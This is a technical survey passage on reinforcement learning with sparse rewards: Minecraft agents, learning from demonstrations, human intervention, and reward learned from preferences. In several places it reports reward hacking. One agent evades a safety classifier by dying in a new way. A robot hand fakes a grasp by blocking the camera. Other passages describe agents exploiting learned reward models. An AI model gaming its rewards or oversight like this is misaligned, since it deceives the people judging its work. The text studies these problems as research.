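Dreamer was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. Earlier agents that collected diamonds had learned from human play or from a sequence of training tasks designed for the game. All ten Dreamer agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, and each trained for about nine days on a single GPU.

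Dreamer received 1 point the first time in each episode that it obtained each of the 12 items on the MineRL scale, from the log to the diamond, so a diamond was worth no more than a log. It also lost 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost, and regained them when the heart recovered. According to Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*, the intermediate rewards prompted Dreamer to choose actions more likely to lead to a diamond. Dreamer used no recordings of human play, but people had specified every stage.

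The set-up also helped in other ways. The agent's input included the largest number of each item it had held during the episode, which showed the milestones it had already completed. It could craft items with single commands. Blocks broke within a few steps, whereas in the normal game the player must hold a button down for hundreds. An agent choosing at random among 25 actions has a chance of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰ of holding the button for 400 steps. Hafner and colleagues argue that learning to hold down a button is not what makes Minecraft an interesting test.

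Other algorithms received the same rewards, which helps to separate the effect of the world model from that of the milestones. In the preprint, Hafner and colleagues report average returns after 100 million steps of 9.1 for Dreamer, 7.1 for IMPALA (a policy gradient method), 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO. The milestones were enough to get even PPO through several stages, and some of the other agents reached the iron pickaxe. Only Dreamer found diamonds, and it did so in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training.

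These results are strong evidence that a world model helps an agent learn from rare rewards, but they don't show that the agent can do without milestones. With Dreamer's discount factor, the reward for a diamond 20,000 steps away is discounted to practically nothing, while the reward for a milestone 2,000 steps away keeps about 0.25% of its value. Dreamer also has no special incentive to explore apart from the entropy term, so if only diamonds earned a reward, it would have to find its first one largely by luck.

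Dreamer 4, a later agent from Hafner and colleagues, obtained diamonds without interacting with the game during training. It learned its world model from recorded gameplay and practised inside that model, so it did not have to discover the task's stages itself.

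## What can human demonstrations and interventions supply?

A recording of one successful attempt can remove most of the exploration problem, because it contains every stage of the task in the right order. In Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost never earns a reward, fifteen minutes of good human play earns many rewards and passes through the states between them.

The gap is even wider in Minecraft with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, where random play almost never breaks a block. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) point out in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that collecting a single log takes 60 consecutive attack actions. Almost anyone who starts a new game gets a log within minutes.

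An agent can copy the actions in a recorded demonstration, keep the recording among the experience it learns from, or start its own attempts from states in the recording.

### Copying the demonstrator

In *behavioural cloning*, a neural network learns to predict what the demonstrator did after each recorded observation. This is supervised learning, so it needs neither a reward nor exploration, and the trained network can serve as the agent's starting policy.

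When the agent acts for itself, a small mistake takes it somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this *compounding error*. Suppose the agent makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps and never gets back on course. On average, it then spends about 5 steps off course in a 100-step episode and about 370 in a 1,000-step episode. Real agents sometimes recover, so this is the worst case.

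Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, recorded a person playing 42 Atari games and found that networks trained only to copy the person's actions scored lower than the person in every game. In Montezuma's Revenge, the person scored at least 32,300 points in each recording, and the network averaged 576. In most games, the network could not match all of the person's actions on the recordings it had trained on.

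A cloned policy can also exaggerate its demonstrators' habits. Minecraft players take no action in about 35% of frames, but Baker and colleagues found that their early models often took no action more than 95% of the time. Removing idle frames from the recordings helped.

The DAgger algorithm deals with compounding error by letting the agent act and then asking an expert what to do in the states it reached. Hester and colleagues note that this requires an expert throughout training and that the agent cannot learn to outperform the expert. Adding reinforcement learning removes both limits, because the agent can learn from the reward whether a departure from the demonstrations was a mistake or an improvement.

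### Keeping demonstrations in the training data

Hester and colleagues' own algorithm, DQfD, combines cloning with Q-learning:

1. The agent first trains on the demonstrations alone, for 750,000 updates. It learns values from the recorded rewards, looking both one step and ten steps ahead, and it also learns to prefer the demonstrator's actions.
2. It then plays the game and stores its own experience alongside the demonstrations. When the store is full, it overwrites its own oldest experience but never the demonstrations.
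3. It keeps training on a mixture of the two, choosing more often the steps where its value estimates were most wrong. Demonstration steps get some extra priority.

The preference for the demonstrator's actions comes from this term, which training tries to reduce to zero:

max over a of [q(s, a) + m(a)] − q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. If the estimate is 1.0 for the demonstrator's action and 0.5 for the best alternative, the term is 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3. It is zero when the estimate for the demonstrator's action is at least 0.8 above the best alternative. Without this term, the agent would have no evidence about actions the demonstrator never took, and Q-learning would spread arbitrarily high estimates for those actions back to earlier states.

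In Montezuma's Revenge, DQfD averaged 4,638 points, compared with 576 for cloning and 0.1 for the same kind of Q-learning without demonstrations. Over the first million steps, DQfD beat Q-learning without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games, and the latter needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The recordings contained only 5,574 to 75,472 steps per game.

In the hardest games, the agent drew on the demonstrations more often as training went on, because each new screen it reached made another part of the recording useful. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) gives a similar reason for continuing to use demonstrations during training. Its example is a robot hand that must pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. If the demonstrations only provide a starting policy, the agent forgets what they taught it about hitting the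 nail while it is still learning to pick up the hammer.

### Starting near the end

Salimans and Chen's method, which Go-Explore later borrowed, uses a recording without copying its moves. Salimans and Chen played Montezuma's Revenge themselves, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and scored 71,500 in about 15 minutes. They then trained an agent with PPO and the game's own score:

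1. Each of 1,024 copies of the game starts from a saved state near the end of the recording, and the agent plays on from there.
2. When at least 20% of attempts match the demonstrator's score for the rest of the game, the starting point moves back a little.
3. Training ends when the starting point reaches the beginning of the game.

For example, an agent learning to get the first key starts right in front of it and needs only one jump. Later it starts further and further back along the route, so it faces only a short unfamiliar stretch each time.

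The trained agent scored 74,500, more than the demonstration. It collected extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen had not known about. Although the demonstration made the reward easy to find, the agent still needed about 50 billion frames of practice, or 26 years of play.

The result was also fragile. When the game randomly repeated a quarter of the agent's actions, its average score fell to about 10,000, close to what MEME scored under the same rule without a demonstration. The researchers could not get the full method to work in Gravitar or Pitfall. They also could not measure how reliably it works in Montezuma's Revenge, because training took too much computation to repeat.

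### Minecraft with little practice

The MineRL competitions tested how much recordings of human play could help agents when practice was limited. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* describes a dataset of more than 60 million recorded steps, or over 800 hours of play. The agents could practise for only 8 million steps, about 110 hours.

*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that none of the 662 submissions obtained a diamond. The winning team scored 61.61 with a form of Q-learning that kept demonstrations in a separate store, much like DQfD. The second-placed team learned from demonstrations alone and scored 42.41. The ninth-placed team used PPO without demonstrations and scored 7.87. The teams' methods differed in other ways, but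 the order matches the Atari results.

In 2021, the winner under similar restrictions scored 76.97 points, fewer than the 99 an agent earns for collecting everything up to the furnace and stone pickaxe. A separate track allowed any technique and any amount of practice. Kanervisto and colleagues report that its winner obtained 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. The team had chosen 20 useful actions, blocked some of them where they made no sense, written a more detailed reward and trained the agent for 2.5 billion frames. Writing knowledge of the game into the program and practising far more was therefore much more effective than learning from recordings with little practice, but the results don't show how much each advantage contributed.

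### Learning from 70,000 hours of video

The web has far more Minecraft video than the MineRL dataset, but the videos don't record which keys the players pressed. Baker and colleagues, at OpenAI, worked around this in four steps:

1. They paid people to play while a program recorded their actions, and used 1,962 hours of this to train an *inverse dynamics model*. Like the inverse model in ICM, it infers each action from the frames around it. It identified 90.6% of key presses correctly in recordings it hadn't trained on.
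2. They collected about 270,000 hours of video, filtered it to about 70,000, and used the model to label the actions.
3. They trained a policy, VPT, to clone those actions, then trained it further on videos of people starting new games.
4. They improved the policy by reinforcement learning over about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, more than 20 years of play, with milestone rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

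An inverse dynamics model infers which action was taken, which is much easier than predicting an action because its input includes what happened next. About 100 hours of labelled play would have been enough to train a useful one.

After reinforcement learning, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The corresponding figures for human players with the same goal and time limit were 57%, 15% and 12%. An agent that started from random behaviour, with the same milestone rewards available, received almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. Dreamer found diamonds without human data, but it used simplified controls.

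The agent also had to be kept from forgetting the skills it had learned from human play. Baker and colleagues replaced the usual entropy term with a penalty for moving too far from the cloned policy, and gradually reduced that penalty. Until the agent learned something better, it therefore tended to act like a human player instead of at random. Without the penalty, it learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, probably because it lost the skills for later stages before they could earn any reward.

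The milestone rewards had limits to discourage hoarding. For example, the agent earned one-eighth of a point per log, up to eight logs. But the rewards could still encourage a poor strategy. After making a wooden pickaxe, the agent can get stone fastest by digging straight down and leaving the crafting table behind, even though it needs a crafting table to turn the stone into its next pickaxe.

### Learning from recordings without playing

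Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play that OpenAI had collected from paid players. Before practising in its world model, the agent also cloned the players' actions and learned to predict rewards for 20 small tasks, such as mining iron ore. During practice, it received a penalty for straying from the cloned policy.

Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. The table compares it with two cloned policies, one trained from scratch and one built on the world model. It gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item:

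| Item | Cloning from scratch | Cloning with the world model | Cloning and practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 97.3 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Cloning does well in the early stages but worse in later ones, as expected if errors accumulate. Practice in the world model barely changes the success rate up to the stone pickaxe but raises it by more than two-thirds for the iron pickaxe.

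People also supplied the order of the stages. During the test, the agent worked through a fixed list of 25 instructions, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds. The list included making three crafting tables so that the agent didn't have to carry one. A cloned policy built on the world model made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes with such instructions and 0.1% without them.

Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT, but that figure counts all 270,000 hours of video collected for VPT, before filtering. VPT was trained to imitate only 70,000 of those hours, which makes the ratio about 28. After practising in the real game, VPT was much better at the last stage, getting from an iron pickaxe to a diamond. About a quarter of its iron pickaxes led to a diamond, compared with one in 40 for Dreamer 4, even though Dreamer 4 had six times as long per episode.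 One possible reason is that Dreamer 4's world model has a memory of less than ten seconds and sometimes gets the player's inventory wrong.

### Rewards for each stage of a robot's task

Robots have no comparable archive of video with matching actions, so researchers try to get more out of a few demonstrations. *Multi-Stage Manipulation with Demonstration-Augmented Reward, Policy, and World Model Learning* (López Escoriza, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) presents DEMO3. This method uses the same demonstrations to train a starting policy and a world model, and to learn a reward for progress through each stage. The learned reward replaces the milestone rewards that a designer would otherwise write by hand.

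DEMO3 was tested on 16 simulated tasks with sparse rewards, using as few as five demonstrations. It improved data efficiency by 40% on average over the best earlier methods, and by 70% on the hardest tasks.

A reward learned from so few examples may be unreliable in situations the demonstrations don't cover. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration and Stable Planning for Sparse-Reward Manipulation from Limited Demonstrations* identifies two related problems. The world model predicts poorly in unfamiliar states, and the agent's objective keeps shifting because its reward changes at the same time as its policy. Its method, QUEST, uses uncertainty estimates to decide when to explore and when to rely on what the agent has learned.

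*WoVR+* (2026) also uses a separate learned reward for each stage, for a real robot's four-stage task. The robot's policy practises in a world model, starting from points where 100 reference recordings entered each stage. This is similar to Salimans and Chen's approach, but it uses a world model instead of saved game states. Stages that fewer recordings reach have fewer starting points.

### Stepping in during training

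A person can also watch the agent practise and help when it gets into trouble. This provides examples from the agent's own mistakes, which demonstrations recorded in advance usually lack. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several versions of this approach for robots. In HIL-SERL, a person takes over the controls, and the agent stores the corrections with both its demonstrations and its own experience. RLIF instead treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so the person needs to recognise that something is going wrong but does not have to correct it perfectly.

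These methods still require a person to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and steer it. *UniIntervene++* gives those jobs to a second learned agent and keeps a person as backup.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used human intervention to prevent accidents. A person watched an agent play Atari games for about four hours and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as shooting its own defences in Space Invaders. A safe action replaced each blocked one, and the agent received a penalty for the attempt. A classifier trained to imitate the person's decisions then took over the blocking.

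The classifier prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. Agents that were penalized for the actions but not blocked from taking them never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the agent kept forgetting how bad the catastrophes were and had to relearn it.

Road Runner was harder. Agents in this game often learn to die deliberately at a precise moment, because replaying part of the first level earns more points than attempting the second. The first classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way, which was to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it. The researchers corrected errors in the classifier's training labels, and deaths fell to 0.0001 per frame, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight. Dying to replay the first level probably also explains why DQfD averaged 50,200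 points in Road Runner when the best demonstration it was given scored 20,200. If so, demonstrations of normal play did not keep the agent from exploiting a flaw in the task reward.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time required as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took a little over four hours of human time, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one catastrophe every 166 observations. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, they occurred only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. Oversight therefore takes more human time as the agent becomes safer, unless the agent deliberately seeks out dangerous situations in a simulator. For an agent exploring Montezuma's Revenge, catching falls from ledges in every room would take an estimated minimum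 of a year of watching.

### When nobody can show the way

Demonstrations are cheapest where people already record themselves. Baker and colleagues estimate that about $2,000 of labelled play was enough to let them use existing videos, whereas paying people to record 70,000 hours would have cost millions.

The demonstrator's skill matters most when the agent cannot find rewards by itself. In Breakout, the demonstrator in Hester and colleagues' experiments never scored more than 79, but DQfD averaged 308 because it could learn from the frequent rewards it found while playing. In Montezuma's Revenge, DQfD needed the demonstrations to find rewards and still achieved less than a sixth of the demonstrator's score. It beat the best demonstration in only 14 of the 42 games.

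No one can demonstrate some tasks, such as proving an open conjecture or controlling a robot that no person can operate well. People may still be able to judge which of two attempts is better, and a reward learned from these preferences can guide the agent, with or without demonstrations.

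## Can a reward learned from human preferences replace a hand-written one?

Most people couldn't write a reward for a backflip, but they can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Preference-based reinforcement learning learns a reward from these judgements. The designer no longer has to choose a weight for every milestone, but someone has to watch the agent, and they can judge only behaviour the agent has already produced.

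### From comparisons to a reward

Most later work builds on a method from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It repeats a cycle:

1. The agent acts in its environment, at first more or less at random.
2. The program picks two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person.
3. The person chooses the better clip, calls them equally good, or says they can't compare them. The program discards pairs that the person can't compare.
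4. A neural network called the *reward model* learns to give each step a reward that fits all the answers so far.
5. The agent trains on these predicted rewards with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Its new behaviour provides new clips.

The reward model learns through the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and converts comparisons into scores, much as chess ratings do:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

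R_A and R_B are the sums of the predicted rewards over clips A and B. If the sums are 1.5 and 0.5, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person will prefer A. If the person prefers B, training raises the predicted rewards for what happened in B and lowers those for what happened in A. If the sums move to 1.2 and 0.8, the predicted probability of preferring B rises from 0.27 to 0.40.

People sometimes press the wrong button even when the clips are very different. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which changes the 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or 0.71. Without this assumption, one such mistake could badly distort the rewards. They also train three reward models, average their predictions, and ask people mainly about pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. In some tasks, however, choosing pairs at random worked better.

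### Backflips and Atari games

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an agent that taught a simulated one-legged robot to backflip, land upright and repeat. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the same trick, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

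Christiano and colleagues hid the task reward from agents in eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. With 700 human comparisons per robotics task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the task reward. Results were more mixed in the Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent beat one trained on the score with the same algorithm. An agent driving at random rarely overtakes another car, but people favoured clips in which the agent was getting closer to overtaking, so it earned reward before it had passed any cars.

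People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost $25. They also found that people have to keep making comparisons throughout training. When all the comparisons were collected at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and its rallies went on indefinitely.

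### Nobody can judge what the agent has not done

The Enduro agent was already driving, so people could guide it gradually by judging clips of its driving. In the DoorKey grid, if the agent has never picked up the key, people have no clip of that to judge. The reward model may still predict some reward for holding the key, but no human judgment supports that prediction.

Collecting more comparisons helps only slowly. If a stage appears in one of every 10,000 clips, it will appear once or twice in 6,800 comparisons. Most of the other comparisons will be between two clips in which nothing useful happens.

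Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran into this problem in nine games. Agents that learned from preferences alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. They therefore first trained the agents on recordings of human play, using deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), so the first clips that people saw came from an agent that could already play a little. In some experiments, the program also paired the agent's clips with clips from the recordings and automatically marked the human clip as better.

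The table compares this last version's average scores with those of DQfD trained on the game's own score. Simulated answers based on the game's score replaced human ones.

| Game | Learned reward | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
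| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward did worse than the task reward in seven of the nine games, though it came from human judgements on less than 1% of the agent's experience. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent made no progress without recordings, but with them it reached about two-thirds of the score that DQfD achieved with the task reward. Recordings also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

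Ibarz and colleagues had expected feedback from real people to work better than simulated feedback in games that require exploration, because people can encourage a promising direction before it earns any points. The annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, but this created "reward pits", places where the agent kept repeating the same fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator also penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Annotators gave wrong answers 5–10% of the time, which did little harm in most games but considerable harm in this one.

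### Exploring before and between questions

Demonstrations aren't always available. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, instead let the agent explore before anyone answers a question. For its first 10,000 steps, it receives only a novelty bonus:

bonus = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour)

Each state's nearest neighbours are drawn from all the states the agent has stored, so the agent gets a higher reward for reaching states unlike any it has seen. People then have varied movements to compare instead of random twitching. PEBBLE also reuses old experience. It recalculates all stored rewards whenever the reward model changes, because the old ones no longer match what the agent should be learning.

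With 1,400 simulated answers, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the task reward in three walking and running tasks. It also taught the one-legged robot a backflip with 50 human answers, compared with 900 in 2017. In another test, a two-legged robot trained on a hand-written reward earned the maximum score by walking on one leg. With 200 human comparisons, a robot learned to use both. But a robot can practise all these skills from its starting position. In Montezuma's Revenge, ten thousand steps of novelty-seeking would probably not reach the later rooms, so people would have no behaviour there to judge.

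Exploration can also continue during training. RUNE, the method of Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the agent a bonus where its reward models disagree:

r = mean prediction + β × standard deviation of the predictions

If three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for a step, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. If all three predict 0.5, the standard deviation is zero and the agent gets no bonus. The bonus leads the agent towards behaviour that people have not yet judged clearly. The designer reduces the bonus's weight, β, over time so that the mean makes up most of the reward.

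Liang and colleagues added this bonus to PEBBLE in simulated tasks with a robot arm. With 5,000 simulated answers, the success rate rose from 94% to 99% for opening a drawer and from 66% to 80% for unlocking a door. The second gain is uncertain, because results varied widely among the five training runs. RUNE also depends on the models' predictions differing where exploration would help, but three models trained without any examples of a door opening may all happen to predict no reward for it.

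More recent methods use both novelty and human preference to guide exploration. *SENIOR* (2025) gives a bonus for reaching states that are both unfamiliar and likely to please people. *UBP2* (2026) plans ahead using a learned model of the environment and accounts for uncertainty. In most of its tests, *UBP2* succeeded earlier than methods without this kind of planning.

### Using comparisons only to choose where to explore

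In all of these methods, a wrong answer can change what the agent is trying to do. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, avoid this by keeping human answers out of the reward. Their method, HuGE, asks people which of two states is closer to a goal. It then works much like Go-Explore with a learned policy:

1. A network learns from the answers to estimate the distance f(s) from each visited state to the goal.
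2. The agent picks a visited state to return to, with a probability proportional to exp(−αf(s)).
3. It travels there and then acts at random for a while, which adds new states.
4. The policy learns by hindsight relabelling, with the actions that led to each state as its examples.

The number α sets how much the agent relies on human preferences. With two visited states at estimated distances of 1 and 3, the agent picks the nearer one 88% of the time if α is 1 and 50% of the time if α is 0. If the estimates are in the wrong order and α is 1, it still picks the better state 12% of the time. The mistake slows the agent down, but the examples in step 4 remain correct because they record where the agent actually went.

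Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, including stacking blocks and working in a kitchen. It did better than a method that trained a reward model on the same kind of feedback. Adding a lot of noise to the answers delayed success but did not prevent it. For the kitchen task, they collected 2,678 answers from 109 non-experts in 13 countries, and the agent learned faster than with simulated answers. A real robot that started from five demonstrations learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 answers over 20 hours.

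The separation protects the policy from bad advice, but on a task with many stages, an agent that people keep steering towards the wrong branch may use up its budget before it reaches the goal, even though it would get there eventually. HuGE also needs a goal that is a state, such as a finished stack of blocks. Success at a backflip or considerate driving depends on how the agent moves, so people have to judge the behaviour itself.

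### Training too hard on a learned reward

A reward model is accurate mainly for behaviour similar to what people have judged. As the agent improves, it moves away from that behaviour and may find something the model wrongly rates highly. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them from scratch. Although the reward models were fully trained from the start, the new agents did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed.

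Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting reward hacking when the reward model kept learning, though performance sometimes dropped temporarily. As soon as an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips and the annotators could mark it down. This works only if annotators can see the exploit. OpenAI describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but placed itself between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers had to add lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

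*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how a language model's performance changes as it trains on a fixed reward model. Human answers are expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to compare 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on these comparisons, then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's score.

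The gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe it in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. If the policy writes *n* responses and the reward model picks the best, the gold score is approximately

R = d(α − βd)

For reinforcement learning, it is approximately

R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the reward model's errors offset it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the first formula peaks at *d* = 2 with a score of 1 and returns to zero at *d* = 4, where all the improvement is gone. The smaller reward model's score does not show this loss.

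Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the answers little better than chance. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard, only had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance from that starting point, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

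In the highway simulation, larger agents exploited a faulty reward that smaller ones did not. Gao and colleagues found no such effect when they compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both reached their best gold score at about the same distance from the starting point. But two sizes are too few to establish whether larger policies exploit a reward more, and both policies began as language models that could already do much of the task.

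The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites 2024 work that found the same rise and fall when a policy learned directly from preferences.

### Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

Even unlimited, error-free answers may leave the reward uncertain. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward *partially identifiable* when several reward functions fit all the data a source could provide. This ambiguity is harmless if all those functions lead to the same best policy. Otherwise, the learning algorithm may settle on a reward that agrees with every answer but leads to the wrong behaviour.

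A constant added to the reward at every step is a simple case. If all clips have the same length, the constant raises both clips' total rewards equally and cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula, so comparisons cannot reveal it. But it can change what the agent should do when reaching the goal ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to a goal worth 1 that is 20 steps away is worth 0.82, as before. If the reward model adds 0.02 to every step, going straight to the goal is worth 1.18 and never reaching it is worth 2, so the agent should avoid the goal.

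If every episode has the same length whatever the agent does, adding a constant to the reward at every step makes no difference. Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. both removed the signals that an episode had ended, because those signals can reveal what the task is. They also rescaled the predicted rewards to average zero, which fixes the constant by convention, since people's answers don't determine it.

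The size of a reward is also hard to learn. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, a person gives the same answer when comparing rewards of 10 and 11 as when comparing 10 and 100. On the MineRL scale, a log is worth 1 and a diamond 1,024. If each clip shows at most one item and people always pick the more valuable one, a reward model that gives 1 for a log and 2 for a diamond fits their choices just as well. But a 1% chance of a diamond is worth about 10 on the MineRL scale and 0.02 under that model, so an agent should choose the chance over a certain log in the first case and the log in the second.

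Something similar happened in Seaquest, where the learned reward did badly. The player controls a submarine and earns far more for bringing a full load of divers to the surface than for shooting enemies. The comparisons did not capture this difference, which was one reason the agent stayed underwater and kept shooting.

### Judging a long task from short clips

Ibarz and colleagues used clips 1.7 seconds long. A clip of that length would show about 1/700 of a 20-minute attempt to get a diamond in Minecraft. A person judging the clip could see the agent chopping a tree, but not whether it already had more wood than it needed.

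People who judge short clips can also recreate the faults of a hand-written milestone reward, because a clip may not show that the agent is repeating the same actions for reward. In Pong, annotators favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so it was sometimes worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball deliberately to get an easy hit after the restart. Each hit looks good on its own, and an agent that repeatedly picks up and drops a key would look equally sensible in a clip of the pick-up. So would one that endlessly collects gems in the treasure room of Montezuma's Revenge.

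Longer clips provide more context but take longer to watch. Christiano and colleagues found them more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. Comparing two complete attempts at the diamond takes 40 minutes and produces one answer, which doesn't show which of the 24,000 actions in each attempt mattered, so the credit assignment problem returns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats comparisons of whole attempts as a weaker form of a reward given only at the end.

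People also have difficulty comparing clips from different stages of a task. *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to reach an object, grasp it and carry it back. A person who sees efficient movement in one clip and a careful grasp in the other has no clear basis for choosing. People shown clips of a robot arm opening a window tended to prefer whichever clip came from later in the task, which gives little information about how to move or grasp. In a task with six equally long stages, five out of six random pairs of clips come from different stages.

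STAIR therefore favours pairs from the same stage. It learns to estimate how hard it is for the current policy to get from one state to another and treats states that are close in this sense as belonging together, so it doesn't need a list of stages. Luan and colleagues prove that if people always prefer certain stages, the number of extra comparisons required by random pairing can grow with the square of the number of stages. In their experiments, STAIR outperformed earlier methods on tasks with several stages and was competitive on tasks with one.

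The proof probably overstates the benefit, because it assumes that every action moves the agent on to the next stage. A real agent can get stuck, and a preference for later stages is then useful because it teaches the agent to move on. STAIR, like the other methods, can only pair clips from stages that the agent has reached.

The BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 tested agents on Minecraft tasks that had no hand-written reward. The agents had to find a cave, make a waterfall, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house in the style of the village. People ranked the entries by comparing videos of the results. The organisers wanted to encourage learning from human feedback, but the winning team in 2021 did not rely on a reward learned from preferences. It trained its agent to navigate by imitating human players, trained a classifier on images that people had labelled, and wrote the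 rules for moving from one stage to the next by hand.

Other recent work changes the unit that people or programs compare. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) trains language-model agents on preferences between whole attempts, between single steps and between groups of steps. This improves credit assignment, but the agent does no further exploring because, after copying demonstrations, it learns from a fixed collection of attempts.

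*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) argues that existing methods waste experience on long tasks. Its algorithm, HPI, learned more efficiently than an earlier preference method, SPPO, on 13 simulated control tasks. Episodes lasted up to 2,048 steps, about a tenth as long as the diamond task. Eleven of the tasks came from a standard set in which robots mainly have to move or keep their balance, so an agent can start earning reward without first completing a chain of stages.

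## Can language models write the reward or choose what to explore?

A novelty bonus gives the agent no more reward for finding a key than for finding any other equally unfamiliar object, but a person who wants to open a locked door knows before the first attempt that the key matters. Large language models have learned much of this kind of knowledge from text, so they may be able to guide the agent towards stages it has never reached.

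Researchers have used language models to write the reward as a program, to judge which events in a game are good, and to propose skills for the agent to practise. In all three cases, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm still trains the agent.

### Writing the reward as code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the simulator's source code with the reward removed. Their method, also called Eureka, then searches for a good reward:

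1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python, each made up of several named terms.
2. PPO trains an agent on each one, and a *fitness function* scores the agent. People supply this function, which is in effect the task reward. On many of the tasks it is simply 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, along with a summary of how the fitness and each term changed during training.
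4. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions, and the cycle repeats for five rounds.

Ma and colleagues ran this search five times per task, for a total of up to 400 training runs. The summary in step 3 matters because a low fitness score doesn't show which term is at fault. Removing the values of the individual terms from the summary lowered the average score on nine standard robot tasks by 28.6%.

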